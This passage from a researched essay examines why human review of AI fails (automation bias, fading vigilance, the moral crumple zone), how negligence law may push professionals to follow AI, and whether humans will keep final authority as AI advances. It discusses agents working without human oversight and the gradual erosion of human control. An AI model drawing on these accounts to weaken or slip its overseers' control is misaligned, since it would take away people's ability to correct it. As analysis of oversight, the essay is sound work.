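Reviewers who over-trust an AI look at the case but give the AI's answer too much weight. Reviewers can also fail because they have stopped paying attention. People who watch for rare events get worse at noticing them, a decline psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. Htin's example is Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021, killing 62 people. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, malfunctioned, and the pilots did not check the engine instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disconnected, they could no longer save the aircraft.

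The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that automation leaves people with the two tasks that suit them least: watching a system that almost always works, and taking over in extreme conditions when it doesn't (as recounted in *The Supervision Paradox*, Naito, 2026).

Monitoring an AI for errors becomes harder as the AI improves. Suppose one scan in 20 shows a bleed and the AI misses 20 of every 1,000 bleeds. A radiologist who reads 120 scans a day will see a bleed that the AI missed about once every eight working days. If a new version misses only 2 in 1,000, the radiologist will see one about every 83 days. Patients are much safer with the new version, but the radiologist gets a tenth of the practice at catching its errors and has more reason to expect that the next report is correct.

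Over-trust and fading attention overlap. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias by how people allocate their attention. But the remedies can differ. A radiologist who trusts the AI too much can write down a reading before seeing the AI's. This wouldn't help someone who supervises a self-driving car for hours, because there is no separate case to judge in advance. That person needs shorter shifts, a colleague or something active to do.

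### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called that position a *moral crumple zone*, after the front part of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The term fits best when the person's share of the blame is much larger than their share of the control was.

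The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona is the usual example. The car's software misclassified the pedestrian, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family and faced no criminal charges. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but Vasquez pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

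Htin is too generous to the driver in attributing the streaming to the vigilance decrement, because attention fades involuntarily and Vasquez chose to stream a show. But Uber could have predicted that some of its drivers would do this after many uneventful hours alone in a car. Federal investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but was also a crumple zone for Uber, because only Vasquez faced a criminal charge although the company had designed the job.

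### The strike on the school in Minab

The most serious recent dispute over human control of AI concerns a school in the Iranian city of Minab. A missile hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, though other counts differ somewhat. Within 24 hours, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and can suggest and rank targets. The system uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

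Officials have mostly blamed people and old data for the school strike in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, who said in March that the school stood in a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard that was probably already on an American target list. Analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance on satellite images, as well as public information about the school. Just Security reports that a preliminary military inquiry pointed to outdated target coding, and that officials thought an AI error unlikely.

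Later reports reflected worse on the reviewers. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The targeting software displayed those warnings. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had recorded changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unnoticed because the military's systems were not connected. In September, Bloomberg also cited reliance on AI, a rushed process and deep cuts to the teams that protect civilians as factors, according to Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike*. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human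 Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, as The Next Web reported that month. News reports differ on what Claude does in general. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reports that it does not create targets directly but helps identify points of interest.

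The accounts largely agree that American forces hit the school and were using outdated information about the site. It remains unclear whether Maven picked out the site or passed on an entry from an older list, whether Claude was involved, and who approved the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that person may still have been unable to prevent the strike. One officer approving 1,000 targets in a day would have had 86 seconds for each, while 20 officers sharing the work would have had almost half an hour. The public does not know how many officers there were. More time would not have helped a reviewer who saw only the old record, which showed a military compound. If CNN's sources are right, though, some officials had a reason to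 check but chose to act quickly instead.

Both companies' statements are consistent with blaming an unnamed officer, as in a moral crumple zone. But blaming the AI would be just as convenient for any commander who ignored a warning. Blaming the AI might also discourage a useful safeguard. Albergotti points out that an internet search could have revealed the school, so an AI that ran such a search on every target would give reviewers some of the information they lacked.

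### Giving the human a definite job

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers should decide what a human is there to do before they require one. Htin builds on two of the roles they describe. A person in a *friction* role slows the decision down. For example, a judge writes down the reasons for a sentence before seeing software's estimate of the offender's risk of reoffending, and has to reconcile the two if they diverge. A person in a *resilience* role takes over in unusual cases, so the system has to show when it is uncertain and which data it relied on. Both differ from a "warm body", who is present but has no influence.

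Good evidence supports asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. But it slows them down. If recording a separate reading adds one minute to the four the radiologist spends on each scan, the radiologist reads 96 scans per shift instead of 120.

The evidence on explanations is less clear. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations made people in a simulated evacuation more likely to follow a robot that pointed away from the crowd. Naito cites a review of 35 studies in which explanations did not reduce automation bias. Yet in the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people improved more with AI that explained itself. These findings are compatible, because an explanation may persuade people to follow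 the AI more often without helping them catch its errors. That would raise their scores as long as the AI is usually right. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task oneself. A reviewer can easily check a suspected bleed that the AI has circled, but checking a report that a scan is clear means examining the whole scan.

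### Duties on deployers and developers

Htin proposes using negligence law to enforce human oversight. A deployer would be negligent if it put a human in charge of a high-risk system without designing the work around human abilities, which includes training people on the system's failures. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Deployers would also report serious failures and near misses to a central database.

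Training on failures is probably the best value, because it gives radiologists practice they lose when the AI is good. A hospital could run old scans with known AI errors through a simulator for a few hours each month. The database would mean paperwork and some embarrassment for hospitals, but they could then learn from bleeds missed elsewhere. It would also address a concern raised by Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, who told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

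The presumption against developers is weaker than it looks because a developer could rebut it with documents showing that it followed each step of a standard. Such documents prove little about whether a tired radiologist can catch the system's mistakes, and a large company could produce them more easily than a small one.

### Proof before reliance

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* proposes a more demanding rule. A public body that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence before the body went ahead. A legislature could no longer make a doubtful system acceptable just by requiring a person to sign off on its decisions.

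Collecting such evidence from ordinary work would be slow. If an AI misses 20 of every 1,000 bleeds, a hospital would need 5,000 bleeds to observe 100 misses. The hospital could instead plant 100 past scans that the AI got wrong among the radiologists' normal cases and count how many they catch. They might catch 70, or 15. The hospital would have to make sure the planted cases didn't affect real treatment, and repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model. Radiologists who know about the test may also be more careful than usual. Such testing is expensive, but a hospital has little basis for relying on its oversight without evidence that it works.

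Naito would limit the AI's output to what people can properly review, by capping daily cases and banning batch approval. The hospital that gives one radiologist 960 scans would have to hire seven more radiologists or leave 840 scans unread by both the AI and the radiologist. Naito accepts that AI use in high-loss fields would shrink, and he restricts his argument to work whose correctness nobody can verify mechanically or statistically. The argument may not apply to brain scans, since later scans and the patient's recovery often show whether a report was right. If it does apply, a strict cap could harm patients whose scans have to wait.

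### When the AI sees what no reviewer can

All these repairs work best when a careful human could recognise the error. Htin considers an AI that finds tumours from relationships between pixels too subtle for the human eye. A doctor cannot verify such a finding, so in the terms of the Hand formula, he writes, the burden of the precaution "approaches infinity". A court could hardly call the doctor careless for failing to verify it.

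Slowing the doctor down doesn't help in that case. A doctor who writes down a reading first will see nothing on the scan, and the disagreement with the AI won't show which of them is right. Naito's caps would give the doctor more time, but the doctor would still see nothing. Training on past failures helps only if those failures had something in common that a person can recognise, such as blurred images or a type of patient the AI has rarely met. An uncertainty warning may still be useful, but the doctor then depends on the AI's own estimate of when it is unreliable.

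Green's test would still work, because a hospital can compare both the AI's findings and the doctors' vetoes with what later happened to the patients. If the vetoes turned out to make no difference or do harm, the hospital would have to stop presenting the doctor as a check on the finding. The doctor could still confirm that the scan belongs to the right patient and ask whether the patient would want the treatment. Someone at the hospital would also have to track the AI's results over time and have the power to switch it off.

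## The duty of care when the AI decides better than the human

Negligence law compares a doctor with a reasonably competent colleague, and a competent colleague uses good tools. If an AI finds more bleeds than radiologists do, a radiologist who works without it, or who disagrees with it and turns out to be wrong, may have trouble persuading a court that they took reasonable care. This could push doctors to follow the AI even when they are legally expected to supervise it.

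Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, explain how this could happen in the United States. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The law measures a doctor's care by what a reasonably competent doctor would do, and this changes when better technology arrives.
2. AI will become measurably better than doctors at some kinds of diagnosis.
3. The law will then require doctors to use AI for those diagnoses.
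4. Once the AI does as well alone as with a doctor's help, a doctor who overrules it takes "a terrible malpractice risk", so doctors will stop overruling it.
5. Hospitals will employ fewer specialists, and medicine will lose skills it still needs, including the skill of noticing when the AI is wrong.

### How the law takes up new technology

The classic American precedent is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about a tugboat that ran into a storm off the Atlantic coast without a working radio. Tugboat owners had no general custom of carrying radios, but Judge Learned Hand still found the owner negligent. He wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

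Courts treated doctors more leniently and long accepted professional custom as a defence. That protection has weakened, and by 2009 courts in almost half of American states judged doctors by whether they had taken reasonable care, regardless of what most doctors did. X-ray cases show how much the law can change. In 1910 a court in Washington State heard that doctors used X-rays only "as a matter of extreme care" and refused to treat the failure to use them as clear negligence. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could support a claim. Automated defibrillators became the expected standard for first responders about ten years after the first clinical articles on them.

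Other examples in the article are less encouraging. In 1974 Washington's highest court found an eye doctor negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a cheap glaucoma test that the profession didn't consider necessary. No other court followed the ruling directly. Electronic monitoring of babies during labour became standard after early studies suggested that it would halve deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those hopes, but juries went on finding doctors liable for not using the monitors properly. Courts could make the same mistake with an AI that does well in early tests.

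American doctors can also defend themselves by showing that a respectable minority of the profession supports what they did. Froomkin and colleagues doubt that this defence would protect doctors who simply refuse to modernise. It should protect them for as long as experts seriously disagree about whether the AI helps, which could be many years.

Cost is unlikely to delay a legal duty to use AI for long, since a hospital can send scans to an AI over the internet without buying a new machine. In the running example, radiologists miss 50 of every 1,000 bleeds and the AI misses 20. If one scan in 20 shows a bleed, 20,000 scans include 1,000 bleeds, and the AI prevents 30 misses. At $200,000 per injury, preventing them is worth $6m, or $300 per scan. Under the Hand formula, a hospital that refused to pay $20 per scan for this AI would be negligent.

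### How much better the AI is

Froomkin and colleagues count an AI as better only if it makes significantly fewer errors of one kind, such as missed tumours, and no more of the other kind, such as false alarms. Few headline figures are enough to show that an AI meets this standard.

The best-known recent figures come from Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). In the system, several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and choose the next question or test, taking its cost into account. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to Park's *의사보다 낫네* (2026), a Korean news report, generalist doctors got 22% right unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On records from American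 emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

An earlier version had scored 85.5% against 20% for 21 doctors. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that those doctors had no textbooks or colleagues to consult. The new study partly meets this objection by giving some doctors reference materials. But the doctors were still generalists, and in a hospital such difficult cases would normally go to specialists or a team. This affects the standard of care, because a reasonable generalist refers patients whose cases are beyond their expertise. The emergency cases are more relevant to ordinary negligence claims, since most doctors rarely see an illness unusual enough to be written up in a journal. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the study was a simulation and did not establish what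 happens to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

Driving offers better evidence in one respect, because the crashes are real. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reported that Waymo's driverless cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Waymo did the analysis itself. The human figure presumably includes drunk, tired and texting drivers, but negligence law compares a driver with a careful one, so Waymo's advantage over that standard is probably smaller. American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, which would mean only about three deaths over Waymo's distance, too few for a reliable comparison of death rates. Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides that same month, after several cars had driven into a construction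 closure.

An AI can therefore be much better than people at a well-defined task, but a claimant still has to show that it is better at the defendant's task. AI can also perform much worse than its best results suggest. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites a study in which AI models of a kind widely used in hospitals missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries.

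### A duty to use AI

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce gave English lawyers some guidance in July 2026, when it stated that a professional can be negligent for not using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the Taskforce's three examples. In the first, a radiologist fails to use an AI that is extremely effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost. In the second, an auditor doesn't use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than any person could check. In the third, a solicitor never tells a client that AI could help to review a huge number of documents.

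The taskforce treats AI as a tool like any other, so a court would ask whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank and specialism would have used it. The answer depends on expert evidence and any guidance from professional bodies. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports that the taskforce also thinks a professional who fails to oversee an AI's output is "likely to be found negligent". Clyde & Co notes that these two duties may be hard to reconcile when the AI is more accurate than the clinician overseeing it.

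The claimant also has to prove that using the AI would have made a difference. If the hospital kept the scan, an expert can test whether the AI finds the tumour on it. This works only if the expert can still obtain the version of the AI that was on sale when the radiologist read the scan.

### A duty to follow it

The taskforce gives no example in which a professional must do what the AI recommends. A radiologist can use the AI, consider its output and still disagree. Froomkin and colleagues' argument is weakest, at least as a claim about English law, where it moves from a duty to use the AI to a duty to follow it. Berz's article largely explains why that step is weak.

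Berz argues that better average performance does not by itself oblige a doctor to use an AI or follow it. A duty to follow arises only if:

- regulators have approved the AI, and it suits this patient
- a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance for England, has endorsed its use
- the doctor can understand, in clinically useful terms, why it reached its result

Even then, the doctor may depart from the AI's advice with good reason, such as when the patient differs from those in the training data, but not merely out of unease.

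Requiring endorsement is sensible because an individual doctor cannot evaluate a neural network between patients. It also fits English practice, where courts already use NICE guidance as evidence of responsible care. Requiring doctors to understand the result is harder to defend. Doctors prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how they work, as long as good trials show that they work. Berz replies that the approval process for AI gives much weaker assurance than drug trials do. That is a good reason for caution now, but it would no longer apply if AI had to pass equally demanding trials. A patient whose doctor rejected a thoroughly tested AI because its result couldn't be explained would have reason to complain.

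Berz also points out that an AI that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular doctor. It would be odd to call a radiologist who misses only 10 of every 1,000 bleeds careless for trusting their own reading over an AI that misses 20. But the standard of care is objective, so a radiologist who misses 80 cannot ask the court to make allowances for their lower skill. Only the best doctors can therefore rely on this argument, and only if someone has tracked their accuracy.

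Averages can also hide harm to particular groups. Suppose the AI misses 10 of every 1,000 bleeds in 90% of patients but 110 of every 1,000 in the other 10%, perhaps because few people like them were in the training data. It still misses 20 per 1,000 overall. If radiologists miss 50 per 1,000 in both groups, the AI misses more than twice as many bleeds in the smaller group as they do. A rule that always required doctors to follow whichever had the better average would leave those patients worse off, which is one of Berz's objections to such a rule. A hospital that knows this can use the AI for the larger group and radiologists for the smaller one, and miss only 14 per 1,000 overall. Berz adds that doctors may have to tell patients in the smaller group about the AI's known weakness before relying on it.

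Berz thinks a doctor who follows an endorsed AI is usually within reasonable practice, but not always. Using it on a kind of case it wasn't built for could be negligent, and so could ignoring a laboratory result that contradicts it. Froomkin and colleagues similarly think a doctor who follows a plainly ludicrous diagnosis would be negligent even after AI becomes the standard.

### Judging people by what a machine would do

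Ryan Abbott, a law professor consulted by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, had proposed a more radical change in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). Once machines are safer than people at a task and can practically replace them, Abbott would judge human defendants by what a machine would have done instead of what a reasonable person would have done.

Suppose a child runs into the road 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour. An alert driver takes about 1.5 seconds to react and needs around 33 metres to stop, so the car hits the child. A machine that reacts in 0.3 seconds stops in about 17 metres. The driver is not negligent under present law, because no careful person could have stopped in time, but is liable under Abbott's test.

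This seems harsh, because the driver did everything a person could do. Abbott accepts that a person's best efforts would eventually not be enough to avoid liability. The best defence of the proposal is that the driver could have let a machine drive. The test would in effect charge people for the extra danger of doing the task themselves, and the child would receive compensation. That defence works only if the machine is a realistic alternative, which it isn't for someone who cannot afford a driverless car or lives where none operate.

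Abbott would also reduce liability for manufacturers that can show their machine is safer than a reasonable person. They would be liable only when the machine acts negligently, and not strictly liable for every defect. This would encourage firms to sell safer machines, but some people injured by those machines would receive no compensation.

In medicine, the test could excuse obvious errors if courts apply it literally. People and AI make different mistakes, so the AI's 20 misses may include a few bleeds that any competent radiologist would see. A radiologist who overlooked one of those could argue that the AI would have missed it too. Courts would have to keep the old standard alongside the new one to prevent this.

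### Lost skill

Froomkin and colleagues think the first patients under the new standard would probably benefit, but they worry more about later ones. Hospitals would at first keep their doctors to check the AI. To save money, they would then give each doctor more cases until the checking became superficial, and finally they would stop using the doctors. Fewer students would choose the specialty, and fewer experts would be left to notice the AI's mistakes.

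It is hard to know how quickly this would happen. The article quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, saying medical schools should stop training radiologists, and it cites a Canadian survey in which fear of AI put students off the field. But it notes that American programmes in diagnostic radiology had just received their highest share of applicants since 2010.

The article also raises a less familiar concern about training data. An AI learns from cases that people have diagnosed and treated. If nearly all new cases come from doctors who followed the AI, the next AI learns mostly from the last one's decisions. Suppose the AI consistently recommends the second-best treatment for some set of symptoms. Everyone with those symptoms receives it, so no records show that another treatment works better.

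This worry is much stronger for treatment than for diagnosis. If the AI misses a bleed, a later scan or the patient's decline will often reveal it, whether or not a radiologist looked at the first scan. But later evidence of this kind can't show how a patient would have done on a drug they never took. Hospitals could compare treatments in randomised trials, which would produce more reliable data than waiting for doctors to disagree with the AI.

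Froomkin and colleagues consider a rule under which overruling an AI would be malpractice only if the doctor was grossly negligent. They worry that doctors would then overrule the AI too often. They prefer to define the standard of care as AI plus meaningful review by a doctor, though they admit that this would be expensive. Some patients would also receive worse care, because a doctor would sometimes overrule an AI that was right. Whether patients benefit overall depends on how often that happens.

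### When review reduces errors

Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its right ones. The errors left after review are the AI's errors that the reviewer misses plus the new errors that the reviewer adds:

error after review = a(1 − c) + (1 − a)f

Suppose the reviewer catches 30% of the AI's errors and overturns only 1% of its correct answers. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

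| AI's error rate | AI's errors | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 9 | 79 |
| 2% | 20 | 6 | 9.8 | 23.8 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 0.6 | 10 | 11.4 |

With no change in skill, the same reviewer reduces a 10% error rate to 7.9% but raises a 2% error rate to 2.38%, because the second case has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil.

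Review helps if the reviewer corrects more errors than they add, so that ac is greater than (1 − a)f. Rearranging gives the break-even point:

a = f / (c + f)

A reviewer who catches 30% of an AI's errors and wrongly overturns 1% of its right answers prevents as many errors as they introduce when the AI's error rate is 0.01 / 0.31, or about 3.2%. If the AI's error rate is lower than that, the hospital gets fewer errors by leaving its answers alone. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who catches 30% of the errors reduces the total only if they wrongly overturn fewer than about 0.6% of the right answers. At 0.2%, the limit is about 0.06%, or one right answer in 1,700.

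A hospital can also check this without estimating *c* and *f*. If a case has only two possible answers, review reduces errors when more than half of the reviewer's overrulings are correct. In the table, the reviewer is right in 30 of 39 overrulings when the AI's error rate is 10%, but in only 6 of about 16 when it is 2%.

The experiment with hotel reviews and birds, one of those Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, shows how much human reviewers of AI answers differ. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks. With its help, people reached 90% on birds, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. They reached only 69% on hotel reviews, so they spoiled more answers than they fixed. Berz cites a more hopeful study of over 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups that combined people and AI did better than either alone because the two made different mistakes.

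The formula weights all errors equally. If missing a bleed does twice as much harm as wrongly suspecting one, a reviewer who corrects mostly misses may be worth having even though total errors rise. Rare disasters are an extreme case. Suppose an AI makes a million decisions at a 2% error rate, and ten of its errors are each as harmful as 10,000 ordinary ones. The reviewer in the table adds 3,800 errors overall. If those are ordinary errors, preventing one disaster outweighs them. This is a good argument for human control over weapons or power grids, provided the reviewer can recognise a disaster in time.

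The share of errors that a reviewer catches may also fall as the AI improves, because the remaining errors may be on scans that nobody can read. If the reviewer catches only 5% of the AI's errors and still overturns 1% of its right answers, review helps only when the AI is wrong in more than about 17% of cases. Errors can also be correlated across cases. Radiologists make somewhat different mistakes from one another, but a faulty AI update can cause the same mistake in every hospital that uses it at once. Someone who reviews one case at a time may not notice the pattern, but someone who monitors all the results might.

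Finally, the formula applies only if the reviewer looks at a random selection of cases. Appeals are not random, and people who appeal often bring new information. Suppose an AI that is wrong in 2% of all cases is wrong in 20% of those that people appeal. The reviewer in the table would raise the overall error rate by checking every case, but would cut the error rate among the appeals from 20% to 14.8%. Hospitals could similarly send radiologists only the scans on which the AI is uncertain, though this would miss errors the AI is confident about.

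Froomkin and colleagues' preferred rule is therefore too broad if it means that a doctor must approve every diagnosis. Requiring review only where it has been shown to help would preserve some human skill with less harm to patients.

### What mock jurors thought of the missed bleed

A radiologist deciding whether to overrule an AI may think less about average error rates than about how a jury would judge the decision. Researchers at Brown University and their colleagues have studied how jurors might judge such decisions in experiments with members of the public.

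In the 2025 experiment, more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in a patient's chest. They were told different things about the AI. For the brain bleed, these shares sided with the patient:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | about 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clear reports are wrong | about a third |
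| The AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |

The defence became much harder when the radiologist had rejected the AI's alert, and at most a little easier when the AI had made the same mistake. According to Brown University, the researchers suspect that people think of AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that AI makes errors too.

In the 2026 experiment, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) found a breach of duty when the radiologist looked at the scan only after the alert, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had also read it beforehand (*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*). With samples of this size, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percentage points.

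The 75% is close to the 72.9% from the year before, which makes both results more credible. The 53% is close to the figure for a radiologist who used no AI, so reading the scan independently first may remove most of the penalty for overruling an alert. The experiment cannot show why, but participants may have given credit for the independent opinion or just for the extra effort.

Real jurors would also hear experts and argue with one another, and most claims settle before trial. But lawyers base settlements on what they expect a jury to do, so even a crude measure of jurors' reactions can influence what hospitals and insurers tell radiologists.

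### Damned either way

The law and the jurors' reactions together put professionals in a difficult position, which Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don’t* sums up in its title. The table shows the radiologist's legal position in each situation.

| What the radiologist does | If the AI is right | If the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI | Little risk | The patient may argue that the radiologist failed to check it |
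| Overrules the AI | The patient has a strong claim, and most mock jurors agree | The patient benefits and nobody sues |
| Doesn't use the AI | The patient may argue that a competent radiologist would have used it | Using it would not have helped |

*Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn* (Pye, 2026) reports that organisations which defend British doctors regard AI as "just another tool", so the clinician remains answerable for relying on it.

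The risks are not equal, however. When a radiologist correctly overrules an alert, the case never reaches court. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 49 of them along with 5% of the 950 clear scans, or about 48. Roughly half of its alerts are then false, and radiologists should overrule them. But a jury sees only the alert that was right, and may conclude that no sensible person would have ignored it.

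The safest course for the radiologist is to accept every alert. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that if a radiologist disagrees with the AI and is wrong, "this will be used against you". Patients then undergo unnecessary follow-up tests that everybody pays for. In a suspected stroke, a false alarm can also keep a patient from getting t-PA in time. A radiologist who never overrules the AI corrects none of its errors and changes none of its right answers to wrong ones, so *c* and *f* are both zero, and the hospital pays for a review that leaves the AI's error rate unchanged.

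Several measures would weaken this incentive. Judges could let juries hear how often the AI's alerts are false, since participants in the 2025 experiment were more sympathetic to radiologists when told the AI's error rates. Hospitals could have radiologists record a reading before they see the AI's output, though this would take some time. Berz recommends recording why a doctor accepted or rejected the AI's advice. This record could also help the doctor in court, because English judges may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it had a duty to keep. In one case, the court viewed a deafened worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had never measured the noise on its ships.

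Froomkin and colleagues' rule limiting liability to gross negligence would remove most of the legal risk of overruling the AI, but it would also leave some wrongly treated patients without a claim. Making the hospital liable for missed bleeds, whether the radiologist or the AI missed them, would preserve those claims. Radiologists would have less to fear from honestly disagreeing with the AI, and the hospital would have a financial reason to find out whether patients benefit when radiologists overrule it.

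## Whether humans keep the final say until superintelligence arrives

Even people who accept that reviewers often defer to AI may think the law has time to adjust. They assume that humans will keep the final say over important decisions until superintelligence arrives, and that legislators can decide then what to change. This assumption combines three claims:

1. Superintelligence will arrive at a moment that people can recognise.
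2. Until that moment, humans will hold final authority over important decisions and use it.
3. When the moment comes, there will be enough time to change the law, and enough people able to do it.

The assumption that humans will keep the final say until superintelligence arrives depends on three conditions. Legislators must be able to recognise its arrival, or they won't know when to act. People must still be using their authority by then, or there will be little left to protect. They must also still have the time and skill to change course, or recognising the moment won't help them.

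### Recognising the moment

AI counts as superintelligent only if it outperforms humans generally, but it has improved unevenly across tasks. In 2026 it proved several famous mathematical conjectures. In the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) writes that such breakthroughs have convinced industry insiders that superintelligence is imminent. Yet Kelly and colleagues found that models from several companies fail when asked how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Researchers call this uneven boundary of ability the "jagged frontier".

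Even on easy questions, whether AI has overtaken people depends on the scoring. In the same test, the best models beat individual people on a single try but fell below the human score when they had to get every variant right every time.

The date of arrival also depends on the definition. OpenAI describes artificial general intelligence, a stage usually placed before superintelligence, as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Suppose there are 100 kinds of work, AI is better than people at 40 of them, and it overtakes people at five more each year. It will be better at most kinds in three years, at 90 in ten years, and at all of them in twelve. Two people who agree on these facts could date the arrival nine years apart if one requires AI to be better at most kinds of work and the other requires all. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) cites scholars who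 think AI already has human-level intelligence and others who doubt that it will reach that level.

The companies building these systems have not settled on a threshold either. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they favour measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They do not say where the first limit should be, only that it should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. For legal purposes, the ability to monitor models is a better test than perplexity because it directly concerns human authority. But people may lose that ability in finance years before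 they lose it in medicine.

Legislators may also be the last to learn how capable AI has become. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios had more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI, where employees were asking whether some internal models could ever be safe to release. In that case, outsiders have never used the most capable systems.

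The claim is easier to apply to single tasks. A hospital can measure when an AI starts to miss fewer bleeds than its radiologists do, and a law can impose duties from that point. Nobody has a comparable test for when AI outperforms humans in general, which is a problem for any bill that depends on superintelligence having arrived.

### AI as subject, user and maker of law

Kolt describes three legal roles that AI agents are beginning to take on, well short of superintelligence.

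First, AI agents can be *subjects* of law, in that their conduct either complies with the law or breaks it, even though they cannot be liable. For example, a company founder gives instructions to several agents and leaves them to work without oversight. One copies material from websites and may breach their terms, another searches patent databases for prototype ideas and may infringe a patent, and a third writes growth forecasts that may mislead investors. No human decides whether the agents comply with the law.

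Agents can also use the law, or be "consumers" of it in Kolt's terms. The founder's agents might buy market data under a contract, negotiate a patent licence or have grounds to sue a supplier that failed to deliver. An agent has no standing to sue, but Kolt points to platforms on which agents can already hire people to act for them. This reverses the usual oversight arrangement, because the AI makes the decision and the human supplies the formal authority.

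Finally, agents can be *makers and enforcers* of law. In 2023 a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation, and the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to do so nationally. Some American federal judges use AI to research case law and draft opinions. Kolt expects that agents may eventually choose which laws to enforce, and against whom. If the same few models draft the statute, the regulations and the judgment, they may repeat the same mistake at each stage. A human judge can notice a drafting error that a model may miss if it tends to make the same errors.

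Kolt presents these roles as a mix of current practice and speculation. In the examples from government, a human still votes on the law or signs the judgment, so humans keep formal authority. In the founder's company, humans have already given up the final say over most individual acts.

People can also hold authority without using it. Perrault, in *The relationship between advanced AI systems and humans in 2075*, imagines a doctor who finds an AI's diagnosis odd but signs off on it, having seen convincing evidence that the AI does better alone than with a doctor's help. That decision is reasonable even if the AI isn't superintelligent, because the AI only has to be better at that one task.

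### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this worry from single decisions to whole societies. Their argument has six steps:

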